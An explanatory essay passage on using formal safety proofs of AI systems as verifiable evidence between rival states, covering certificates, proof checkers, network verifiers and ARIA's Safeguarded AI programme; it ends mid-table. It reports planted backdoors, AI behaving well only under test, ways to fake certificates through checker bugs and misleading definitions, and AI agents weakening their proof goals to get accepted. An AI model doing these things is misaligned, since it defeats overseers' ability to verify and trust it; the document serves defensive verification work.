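# Formal safety proofs for AI as evidence in agreements between rival states

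## What is a safety proof certificate, and why would a rival want one?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a research programme in computer science that aims to build AI systems with a mathematical proof, or a comparably strong numerical guarantee, that they will behave safely. Engineers already prove similar properties of some aircraft controllers and a few small pieces of critical software. The programme's proponents want to do the same for much more general AI systems, including ones more intelligent than humans. They also claim that parties that don't trust each other could check the proofs for themselves, much as states check compliance with nuclear treaties. Whether that would work between rival states, which have reasons to deceive each other and to keep their AI secret, depends a good deal on what the proof contains.

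### World model, specification, verifier, certificate

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gave the programme its standard definition. It bases a safety guarantee on three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier determines whether the AI meets the specification in the world the model describes. In the best case, the verifier also produces a proof certificate, a mathematical object that a program can use to confirm a stated claim about a system.

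As a toy example, suppose the world model gives the gap between a self-driving car and the car ahead as $x^2 - 2x + 2$ metres, where $x$ is whatever setting the AI picks, and the specification requires a gap of at least 1 metre. The formula can be rewritten as $(x-1)^2 + 1$. A square is never negative, so the gap never falls below 1 metre, whatever the AI does. The rewritten formula is the certificate. Finding it takes a small idea, but a program can check it just by multiplying out the bracket, so nobody has to trust the person who found it.

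Suppose the modeller got a number wrong and the real gap is $x^2 - 2x + 1.5$. The certificate is still valid, but the car can come within half a metre of the one ahead.

The general definition has the same feature. A policy $\pi$ is the AI's rule for choosing its next action, given everything it has observed and done so far. A world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modeller may not be able to attach a single probability to some things, such as human behaviour. A specification $\psi$ assigns the policy and world model a value $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, which could, for instance, stand for the probability of serious harm. The verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result lies in some permissible range.

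Because $\psi(\pi, m)$ depends on $m$, and the definition has no term for the policy's safety in the world itself, every guarantee is relative to the model and to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this. They require the model to cover all future effects relevant to the specification, but no proof can establish that it does. They also give a simple estimate of the effect of model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in ten thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 90 per cent, even if the proof contains no mistakes.

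Their answer to the worry is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them in writing. That seems right, and having them in writing matters more between rivals than inside one company, because a rival can only dispute assumptions it can see.

Under the definition, a guaranteed-safe system need not have a proof certificate. The guarantee may instead be a bound on a probability, or an estimate that approaches the right answer as the computation runs longer. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10 and ask for level 8 or higher. At level 8, the verifier searches the space of possible inputs and can calculate, after a finite time, how much of that space it has left uncovered. This may be excellent evidence for the engineers who ran the search, but anyone else has to trust them or repeat it, which normally requires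 a copy of the AI. Formal proofs start at level 9, and from that level up the evidence is an object that one party can give to another.

### What a proof adds to testing

Developers now judge the safety of an AI system mostly by testing it. They give it a finite set of prompts and count the bad answers, or they ask skilled users to provoke the worst behaviour they can, which is called red-teaming. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British funding programme, points out that although a failed test gives confidence that a problem exists, a pass gives very little confidence that some other way of prompting wouldn't reveal one. Users also embed models in programs that call them repeatedly, which creates far more conditions of use than any list of test questions can cover.

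Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The inference is uncertain because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. It also holds only while road conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to the cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the test results may no longer apply.

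A proof covers every case in the world model rather than a sample of them. The certificates that Dalrymple has in mind mostly support claims of one form: for every course of events in which condition $A$ holds at time $t_0$, the probability that condition $B$ holds at time $t_1$ lies within stated bounds. There can be infinitely many starting conditions, as there were for the setting $x$ of the toy car, and the proof covers them all at once. This removes the doubt about untested inputs but not the doubt about whether the model is right, and tests and measurements are still the natural way to address that.

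A rival has even more reason to prefer proof to testing. If the other side runs the tests on its own machines, the rival has to believe that it tested the real system, published all the results and did not tune the system to the questions. Even a rival that ran the tests itself could miss a great deal. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that a developer can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret input sets off) which is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger, and that an AI might recognise the test environment and behave well only there. A planted backdoor is an unlikely concern between a company and its customers, but it is one of the first things an inspector should suspect between hostile states. A sound certificate whose specification excludes the hidden behaviour would rule it out even if nobody could find the trigger, because the proof has to hold for the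 triggering input as well.

Some test-like evidence can avoid part of this problem. Dalrymple also considers certificates that record a randomised search, with the random numbers drawn from a public source. A checking program could then confirm that nobody had picked convenient samples. This would remove one way of cheating, but the record would still support only a statistical estimate.

### Three meanings of "verifier"

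The word "verifier" is confusing here because three fields use it differently. In the guaranteed-safe literature, it means the tool that produces the guarantee. In cryptography, it means the party that receives a proof and has to be convinced by it. In arms control, to verify is to find out whether the other side is keeping a treaty, and the verifier is the inspecting state or an agency that acts for it. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word in two ways within a single paper, defining the verifier as the source of the certificate but using "verifier code" in a footnote for the short program that checks a finished proof.

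Below, "verifier" has only the first meaning. The checker is the program that accepts or rejects a certificate. The proving state is the state that offers a certificate about its own AI, and the checking state is the rival that examines the certificate.

The checking state doesn't need to trust the verifier, which can be huge, secret and itself full of AI, just as nobody needs to trust the person who found the formula for the car. It does need to trust the checker, which is not much to ask if Dalrymple and colleagues are right that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the job. After the checker accepts a certificate, the state's officials, who have intelligence services and remember past deceptions, still have to decide how much weight to give the accepted statement.

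### The claim about minimal trust

In one paragraph of the paper's discussion section, Dalrymple and colleagues write that guaranteed-safe AI can help parties with different interests coordinate, because a certificate shows that a system conforms to specifications that all the parties can audit, "in a way that requires minimal trust among said parties". They add that international relations scholars and practitioners consider such low-trust verification critical to coordination. As an example, they say that states ratified several nuclear treaties largely because each could verify that the others were not using their nuclear activities for military purposes.

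The paper's argument ends there, without a protocol that specifies who sends what to whom, what the checking state gets to see, or what happens when a check fails. The paper also names no treaty and cites no source for the comparison. These omissions are a minor fault in a paper about technical foundations, but they leave the claim as a conjecture that others would have to work out.

The rest of the paper gives good support for the claim about checking. A mathematical argument is equally valid whether it comes from an enemy or a friend, and a short checking program can settle whether it is valid. But the sentence relies on all parties being able to audit the specification and to see which system is claimed to conform to it. It also omits the world model, which the guarantee depends on too.

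Nuclear inspections differ on this last point. Inspectors who check that a state is not diverting nuclear material visit sites, measure what they find and seal containers, so their evidence starts from a physical object in front of them. A certificate is a file about another file, and someone still has to show that the file it describes is the one running on a particular machine.

### The programme that set out to build this

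Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research, comes closest to attempting the full idea. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed the programme and published the first version of its thesis in February 2024. The central device was a gatekeeper, a component that allows an AI's proposed action only if it passes a formal safety check. The programme's first funding call, worth £3.5 million, covered the first of three technical areas (ARIA, 2024).

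The 2024 plan was openly international. Dalrymple hoped to build a global scientific consensus that developers could use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees, within fifteen years, while still collecting more than 5 per cent of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime. He supported this with a small game-theoretic model in which two players choose between the guaranteed path and the mainstream one. What they should do depends on how long the guaranteed path takes and how much it earns in the meantime. He estimated that people at the time expected 30 years and 3 per cent, and at those values the players don't want to cooperate. A successful programme was supposed to shift expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent, where the game becomes a stag hunt, meaning that the guaranteed path is each player's best choice provided that the other takes it too.

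Certificates would help to meet that proviso. A stag hunt has a second stable outcome in which both players race, each because it expects the other to. To avoid it, a player needs some reason to believe the other will show restraint, and Dalrymple's model does not include a way to get one. The thesis briefly mentions a way in its rules on intellectual property. The modelling language and proof checker were to be open-source because they would ultimately support a "global assurance mechanism", through which several actors could verify certificates from each other's AI systems against internationally agreed norms. The machine-learning work was to stay in a secure facility to prevent leaks of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained network. The plan therefore combined open proofs with secret models, but it did not explain how to check one against the other. Its near-term partners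 were also friendly countries. The thesis singles out those exempt from ATAS, Britain's security clearance for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, and that list includes the United States but not China or Russia.

ARIA changed the programme's direction in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. He now expected many of the capabilities that a dedicated machine-learning team would build to arrive by default, which made such a team look much less valuable. He had already thought it more likely than not that he would select no team, and ARIA stopped the selection just before applications closed. It now planned to build a broader set of tools, with a formally verified firewall as the likely first demonstration.

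ARIA retreated a second time in 2026, when it dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids and turned to cybersecurity. On its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA explains that developers had made high-risk, dual-use AI openly available, which it had thought they might not do. The gatekeeper was meant to be a safer way to deploy such AI than a general chat interface, but developers deployed it through chat interfaces anyway.

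Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, then took over as director. In a new thesis in May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, she moved the £18 million once meant for machine-learning work into tooling. She also wrote that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate instead on making society more resilient. The latest step is a set of eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. Their targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android phones.

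None of this counts against certificates as evidence. ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the limited time for reaching agreement, and nobody has reported trying and failing to persuade a distrustful party with a certificate. But the programme's main effort now goes into verified software, which is useful to a country whatever its rivals do.

One trace of the older ambition remains in Ammann's list of open problems, which includes how to pass a proof from one organisation to another so that it remains convincing. The recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question, and may have to check it without seeing sensitive information. Her examples are a regulator receiving a vendor's safety case and one team building on another's component. She says that several fields, including cryptography, are relevant but will take further work to adapt.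 Both requirements are harder to meet when the recipient is a hostile government.

### What would make a certificate count between rivals

The definitions and the trust claim together imply five conditions. A certificate that fails any one of them gives the checking state little reason to change what it believes or does.

1. The rival can check it. The checking state must be able to run a checker that it trusts, on its own machines, and reach a verdict without help from the proving state.

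2. It keeps secrets. A proof about a policy $\pi$ ordinarily refers to $\pi$, and for a neural network that means the weights. No state will hand its best AI to a rival in order to show that the AI is safe, so the check has to work without exposing the model.

3. It is bound to the real system. The checking state needs binding, which is evidence that the system described in the proof is the system actually running. Otherwise the proving state can certify a harmless model and switch on a different one.

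4. Both sides share its premises. The checking state has to accept the world model as accurate enough and the specification as a fair statement of what safe means. This can conflict with secrecy, because a good model of how an AI acts on a power grid or a military network is itself something that a state would want to hide.

5. It bears on what the rival fears. The proofs within easiest reach concern narrow properties, precisely stated claims about limited behaviour, such as a controller keeping a quantity within bounds. A rival is more likely to worry about controllability, the broad claim that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system in all circumstances that matter. It will also worry about who those people are. An AI weapon that always obeys its owner could meet its owner's specification perfectly, and a proof of that would give the other side nothing to relax about.

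## How can a rival check a proof it did not write?

The first of the five conditions has the longest engineering record. In the 1990s, computer scientists worked out how to accept a program from an untrusted source by checking a proof attached to it. Later researchers extended the method to neural networks and also found many ways for a false proof to pass the check.

### Why checking is cheaper than finding

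A single bad input shows that a controller is unsafe, but a claim of safety covers every input. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that settling such a claim for neural networks is NP-hard. Every known method can therefore take impractically long in the worst cases.

Checking a finished proof is much easier than finding one, as it was for the toy car, because each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, stress that this check always ends within a number of steps known in advance. They also prove that any program that stops searching for a proof after a computable number of attempts will give up on infinitely many statements that have proofs. So a rival learns little from a missing certificate, since the system may be dangerous or the verifier may have stopped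 too early.

The more of the reasoning a proof records, the less work is left for the checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example with four conditions on two yes-or-no quantities: (1) $p$ or $q$, (2) $p$ or not $q$, (3) not $p$ or $q$, (4) not $p$ or not $q$. No choice of $p$ and $q$ satisfies all four. An older proof format would list only the intermediate conclusion "$p$" and then the contradiction, and the checker would have to search for the conditions behind each. A newer format, LRAT, lists those conditions too. Conclusion 5 is "$p$", which follows from 1 and 2 because if $p$ were false, condition 1 would force $q$ to be true and condition 2 would fail. The contradiction then follows from 5, 3 and 4. The checker only has to follow these references, so its program can be very short.

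### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, used this difference to let the core of an operating system run binary programs from an untrusted source. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described the general scheme. The party that will run the code, the consumer, first publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and their preconditions, what holds when the foreign code starts, and what the code must restore before it returns. The producer compiles its program, proves that the compiled code obeys the policy, and attaches the proof. The consumer checks the proof once and can then run the code as often as it likes without further safety checks.

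The producer and the consumer both run a program that goes through the machine code instruction by instruction and computes a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the code obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula, and the consumer recomputes it from the code it received and accepts only a proof of that formula, so a valid proof about a different program is useless. Necula observes that most tampering with the code or the proof makes the check fail, and that in the few cases where it still succeeds, the altered code is also safe. The scheme needs no signatures or outside authority.

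The rival must still rely on the trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to guarantee the property it states. In Necula's scheme, the trusted base consists of a simple checking program and the consumer's own policy, both of which the consumer controls.

A state that examines a rival's AI is in a weaker position than Necula's consumer, which has the code, wrote the policy alone and runs the program on its own machine. The AI stays in the rival's country, and the two governments have to negotiate the policy. But the work is still divided the same way, with the rival searching for the proof and the examining state checking it, which takes much less work.

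### A water tank

Suppose a controller has to keep the water level $x$ in a tank between 3 and 7 metres. At each step it adds or removes an amount $u$, while rain, leaks and consumption change the level by some unpredictable amount $d$. The world model is

$$x' = x + u + d, \qquad |d| \le 1,$$

where $x'$ is the next level. A network with two neurons computes

$$u = 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x) - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5),$$

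where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds water when the level is under 5 and removes it when the level is over 5.

The certificate is the interval $[3,7]$, offered as a set of levels that the tank can never leave. The checker has to confirm that the starting level lies in the interval, that the interval contains no unsafe level, and that one step from anywhere inside it ends inside it. The first two are immediate. The third splits into two cases, in each of which the network is a straight line:

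- If $x \le 5$, the second neuron outputs 0, so $u = 0.5(5-x)$ and $x' - 5 = 0.5(x-5) + d$.
- If $x \ge 5$, the first neuron outputs 0, so $u = -0.5(x-5)$ and again $x' - 5 = 0.5(x-5) + d$.

If the level $x$ is between 3 and 7, it is at most 2 away from 5, so $|x'-5| \le 0.5\cdot 2 + 1 = 2$ and the next level $x'$ is also between 3 and 7. The same argument applies to every later step, so this short calculation covers infinitely many levels and every possible sequence of disturbances.

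The interval $[4,6]$ fails the third check because $0.5\cdot 1 + 1 = 1.5$, and the level may be at most 1 away from 5. The tank is still safe if it starts in that interval, so a rejected certificate doesn't prove that the tank is unsafe. The interval $[2,8]$ passes the third check but is also a bad certificate, because it contains unsafe levels. If someone changes both weights in the network from 0.5 to 0.4, the bound for $[3,7]$ becomes $0.6\cdot 2 + 1 = 2.2$ and the checker rejects it. In this case the tank is unsafe, since a level of 7 can rise to 7.2. The original controller has no margin. At level 7 with $d = 1$, the tank ends at exactly 7, so the proof holds only if the bound on $d$ is correct.

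### Certificates for harder systems

The interval is an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave. When the set has a complicated shape, engineers often describe it with a barrier function, a formula $B$ that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one. The checker confirms that a step from a state with $B \le 0$ never leads to a state with $B > 0$. For the tank, $B(x) = |x-5| - 2$ works, because the arithmetic above gives $B(x') \le 0.5\,B(x)$.

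Supermartingales can be used to prove an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A supermartingale is a quantity whose average value after the next step is never higher than its value now, like the money of a gambler in a fair or unfavourable game. If the gambler starts with £1 and can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching £100 is at most 1 per cent. Similarly, the country providing the proof can supply a function $V$ that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state of the system, and doesn't rise on average. The probability of the system ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of $V$ at the start.

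A Farkas certificate shows that a list of linear inequalities has no solution. It is just a list of multipliers. In the tank's first case, a level below 3 after one step would require

$$x - 3 \ge 0, \qquad d + 1 \ge 0, \qquad 3 - (0.5x + 2.5 + d) > 0.$$

The checker multiplies the first inequality by $\tfrac12$ and the others by 1, then adds them. The terms on the left cancel, leaving the contradiction $0 > 0$. The certificate is the list $(\tfrac12, 1, 1)$, and *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time to check such a list grows only in proportion to the size of the inequalities and the numbers in them. The solver that finds the multipliers may use rounded decimals, but *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes that the checker use exact fractions, so that rounding errors can't make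 it accept an invalid proof.

Invariants, barrier functions and supermartingales are hard to write by hand for complicated systems, so Ammann wants AI to learn them as neural networks while the checker stays small. This is a good idea, but *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) mentions that a barrier function stored in a network is itself unverified. Someone still has to prove that it satisfies its conditions in every state, which means proving something about another neural network. The proof's author would have to send this second proof along with the network, or leave the rival to do a large search.

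### Network verifiers that write proofs

Marabou, a widely used verifier for neural networks, takes a network and a description of bad behaviour and searches for an input that produces that behaviour. Where a neuron's on-or-off state matters, it splits the problem into two branches, one for each state. If every branch ends in contradictory inequalities, no such input exists.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) modified Marabou to record this search as a tree with a Farkas certificate at the end of each branch, and added a simple separate checker. In tests, the checker failed to reach a contradiction at 77 branch ends, probably because of rounding in Marabou. A checker should catch such errors. A larger gap for a rival is that the recorded proof starts only after Marabou has simplified the problem. The checker can confirm that the simplified problem has no solution,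 but not that the simplification was correct.

The checker can also contain mistakes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) rebuilt the checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It proved that whenever the new checker accepts a certificate for a list of constraints, those constraints have no solution. Checking a network's proof inside the large general-purpose proof assistants was still a plan in May 2026, when *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification* expected the necessary components to work together.

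The proofs can be enormous, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final contradiction doesn't use, which cut the size of the proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average and the checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. Marabou ran 7 to 20 per cent longer as a result. This is a good trade between rivals, since the extra work falls on the proving state, but the proofs can still grow exponentially. Although checking a proof takes less computation than searching for one, neither is feasible for a big enough network.

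### Small kernels

Some safety arguments can't be reduced to linear inequalities. For richer mathematics, people use a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light in which an author builds a proof from basic logical steps. In most of these systems, only a small component called the kernel can mark a statement as proved. The kernel checks every step, whether it comes from another part of the program or from an AI that writes proofs. According to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines of code, which is few enough for a person to check by hand.

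Referees spent five years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, a 400-year-old claim about the densest way to stack spheres, and would say only that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. Hales then led a project to redo it by machine. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, reports that the main text alone came to about 1.3 billion basic steps. Nobody can read that many steps, but a sceptic can read the kernel, the small program that checks them. According to Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, the reason to believe such a proof at all is that the reader can understand this program instead of the proof itself.

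This works only if the kernel is correct. Adams writes that virtually all theorem provers have been logically unsound in some earlier version. Such an error, called a soundness bug, lets someone prove the statement False, from which every other statement follows in ordinary logic. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large mathematical collaboration in Lean, calls these bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". Honest users seldom find one by accident, but a proving state with something to hide would search for one, and such searches became much easier in 2026.

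### Lean in the summer of 2026

On 22 July, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug was fairly harmless, because an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel to exploit it. It did not affect Comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, produced with AI assistance. Lean accepted it, and so did an older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel for Lean proofs. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained why in an account excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but an unrelated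 bug made it wrongly accept a certain kind of expression, and the false proof put such an expression there. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the bug report. Lean (2026) warned in the notes to the repaired version that the bug worked even against comparator.

In September, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found using the company's internal models. Nanoda also accepted the false proof built on one of them. Another overflowed a counter in memory, on machines with at least 18 gigabytes free. Lean (2026) notes that all three need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source, such as a certificate from a rival. The same month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a bogus proof that exploited a flaw in a function for cutting up text. The company found the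 flaw while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean displayed its blue checkmarks for the bogus proof even though the kernel's logic was sound in this case.

Lean probably isn't worse than its competitors. It has attracted a lot of attention, and *Why is it all in the kernel?*, on the blog Machine Logic, describes soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. Philipp, who works at a German security company, reports defects in three more proof checkers, including the widely used drat-trim. Encouragingly, the people who found these bugs reported them all. But a state that found one with its own model would have a strong reason to keep it secret and use it later to pass off a false certificate.

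### Axioms, definitions and notation

A dishonest author may not need a bug. The simplest trick is to add an axiom, a statement the system accepts without proof. An axiom that contradicts the others makes everything provable, and Adams warns that the contradiction can be extremely subtle. Proof assistants can list the axioms behind a theorem, which exposes crude versions of this trick. But the list doesn't protect against a kernel bug. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, records that the bug behind the Collatz "disproof" yields a proof of False with no axioms.

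An author can also present a proof of one true statement as a proof of something else. For the tank, suppose the certificate's final line is "the level is always safe", but a file several thousand lines earlier defines a safe level as one with $x \ge 3$ *or* $x \le 7$. Every number satisfies that definition, so the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid, the kernel has no bugs and the list of axioms is clean. Pollack divides the problem of believing a proof into two questions. A machine can answer the formal question, "Is it a theorem?", but a person has to answer the informal one, "What theorem is it?", by reading the statement, its assumptions and every definition it depends on.

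Even that reading depends on software, because a person reads displayed text while the checker works on an internal structure. If a proof's author invents a symbol that the system displays as the numeral 7, a careful reader will approve the wrong theorem. Pollack therefore asks for an official notation that the system can both print and read. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) turned this into a test of whether a system can correctly read back the formulas it has printed. Kubota writes on the Isabelle mailing list that Wiedijk and Adams each acted as malicious users to see how well various provers would resist them.

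Weak statements also arise without malice. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote security software and proved it correct. One agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still passed because nobody had specified the order of the fields, and the error surfaced only when the first encrypted message exchanged with another program failed. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) found that AI agents tend to weaken what they have to prove, or add unsound assumptions, if that gets the proof accepted. A proving state could therefore hand over a misleading certificate that its own officials believe.

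### What the checking state can do

The checking state should write its own checker and ask for certificates in the simplest format that can express the claim. The Lean bugs involved complex kinds of definition, speed optimizations and memory management, and a program that multiplies and adds fractions has much less room for such bugs. A checker for the tank would take an afternoon to write. Simple formats can also handle large proofs. Philipp's LRAT checker accepted proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes on a laptop and ran about as quickly as a fast unverified checker. The state does need a proof that the safety claim holds whenever a certificate in the simple format is accepted, but it can produce this proof itself and needs to do so only once, much as the Imandra work did for Marabou.

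Even a short program needs hostile testing. AI agents wrote all of Philipp's checkers and proved them correct, and no human reviewed the code. When he deliberately introduced errors, one altered version still passed verification even though it printed "verified" for every certificate it rejected, because the proof did not cover the line that prints the verdict. In a related tool, an independent reviewer found that two components read one specially crafted symbol differently, which let a false claim through even though the tool's own tests had all passed. Philipp has fixed both faults.

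Running several proof checkers helps if they are independent. Kumar's Collatz proof had to exploit two separate bugs, which is harder than exploiting one. Lean4lean, a third checker, shared Lean's bug because its developers had copied that part of the design. Kumar's proof also shows that a clever author can target two checkers at once if both are public. A state could therefore publish the logical rules and keep its own implementation secret, so that the other side can't test proofs against it in advance. If the secret checker rejected a certificate, the proving state might claim that the rejection was unfair. But the checker could identify the step that failed, and both sides could examine that step openly.

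The best protection against misleading statements is probably Necula's, in which the distrustful party writes the statement. Lean users already do this with a challenge file, which contains the theorem and its definitions and leaves only the proof for the other side to fill in. For the tank, the checking state would write down the model, the network and the range from 3 to 7 in its own notation, so the other side could not insert a false definition of "safe". This defence is incomplete, because a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem got past a tool of this type in a January 2026 discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), but it leaves the proof's author with only the checker to attack. To write the statement, the checking state must also know what it wants to rule out and be able to refer to a network that the other side may refuse to show it.

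## How much can be proved about today's neural networks?

A rival state can only check certificates that someone has produced. A person can write one by hand for the two-neuron tank controller, but for anything much larger, the proving state needs a network verifier such as Marabou. Network verifiers now give complete answers about many small controllers and image classifiers, but they are far from being able to prove that a frontier language model is safe in any useful sense.

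### Pushing a range of inputs through a network

Verification software takes a whole range of inputs at once and calculates limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer. Researchers call this bound propagation, and its crudest version records only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron.

In the tank, suppose the level $x$ is between 3 and 7 metres. The first neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(5-x)$, and the second, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$, then each output a value between 0 and 2. The controller's adjustment $u$ is half the first output minus half the second, so it lies between −1 and 1. Adding the lowest values gives a next level of $3-1-1=1$ metre, and adding the highest gives $7+1+1=9$ metres.

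These limits are correct, but they are too loose to prove that the level stays between 3 and 7. They allow for the controller adding a full metre of water when the tank is already at 7 metres, which the controller never does. This happened because the calculation used separate ranges for the level and the adjustment, and ignored how the adjustment depends on the level.

Better verifiers keep that connection by trapping each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ lies between −2 and 2, then

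$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \tfrac12 z + 1$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To find the highest possible next level, the verifier replaces the first neuron by its upper line and the second by its lower line, and sets the disturbance $d$ to 1. Writing $t$ for $x-5$, it gets

$$x' \le 6.5 + (0.75 - 0.5\alpha)\,t.$$

Since $t$ is at most 2, the slope $\alpha = 0$ gives an upper limit of 8 metres, which is still too loose, but $\alpha = 1$ gives exactly 7. The matching calculation for the lower limit gives 3, which completes the proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest won by α,β-CROWN, a verifier that adjusts such slopes automatically, much as training adjusts a network's weights.

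### Why the cases multiply

In deeper networks, the slack at each neuron feeds into the next layer, and often no choice of slopes gives tight enough limits. The verifier then has to split the problem into two cases, one with a chosen neuron on and one with it off, as Marabou does. In each case the neuron's output is a linear function of its input, so its slack disappears.

Each split can double the work. Ten neurons have up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ on-and-off patterns, and twenty have up to about a million. The networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons and so up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers can still handle these networks because they can eliminate most patterns without checking each one. If bound propagation shows that 280 of the 300 neurons never switch within the range in question, at most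 $2^{20}$ patterns are left, and the verifier can settle many of those before it has split all 20 remaining neurons.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced the verifier that first handled the ACAS Xu networks. The verifier treats each neuron's input and output as separate unknowns and at first allows their values to be inconsistent. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the method is practical because many problems don't need a split on most neurons.

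Katz and colleagues also proved that the exact problem is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on every ReLU network would also be fast on a huge family of famously hard puzzles. The idea of the proof fits on a very small network. Take the four conditions from the earlier proof-checking example: $p$ or $q$, $p$ or not $q$, not $p$ or $q$, not $p$ or not $q$. Let $p$ and $q$ be network inputs between 0 and 1, and give each condition a neuron that outputs 1 when the condition fails:

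$$\mathrm{ReLU}(1-p-q),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(q-p),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(p-q),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(p+q-1).$$

The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of the four neurons' outputs. If $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, then $y_1$ reaches 1 only when all four conditions hold. But the inputs $p = q = \tfrac12$ also give $y_1 = 1$, because they make all four neurons output 0. To rule out such inputs, the network needs a second output, $y_2$, which adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ for each input $x$. That expression is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The question "can this network output $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$?" therefore has the same answer as the logic puzzle, which here is no.

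The same method works for puzzles with thousands of conditions. Edoardo Manino uses a version of it in the competition to test verifiers on problems whose answers he already knows.

For a rival, the more important consequence is that a safe network may have no short proof of its safety, although a single bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe. If every safe ReLU network had a short certificate that a program could check quickly, so would every logic puzzle without a solution, and most complexity theorists believe this is false. So the enormous proofs that Marabou sometimes produces aren't just a defect of its format, and on the worst networks neither a better format nor a more capable AI prover would help. The theorem leaves open how many of the networks people actually train are like that.

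### What the 2026 competition measured

The competition, which has run every year since 2020, is the best evidence on this. The organisers run each verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. In 2026 the main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks, with an average limit of about 140 seconds. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182.

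The results of α,β-CROWN on five of the 24 sets of questions, taken from Ladner and colleagues, give a better idea of where the limits lie:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 min | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 1.5 min | 6 | 6 | 0 |
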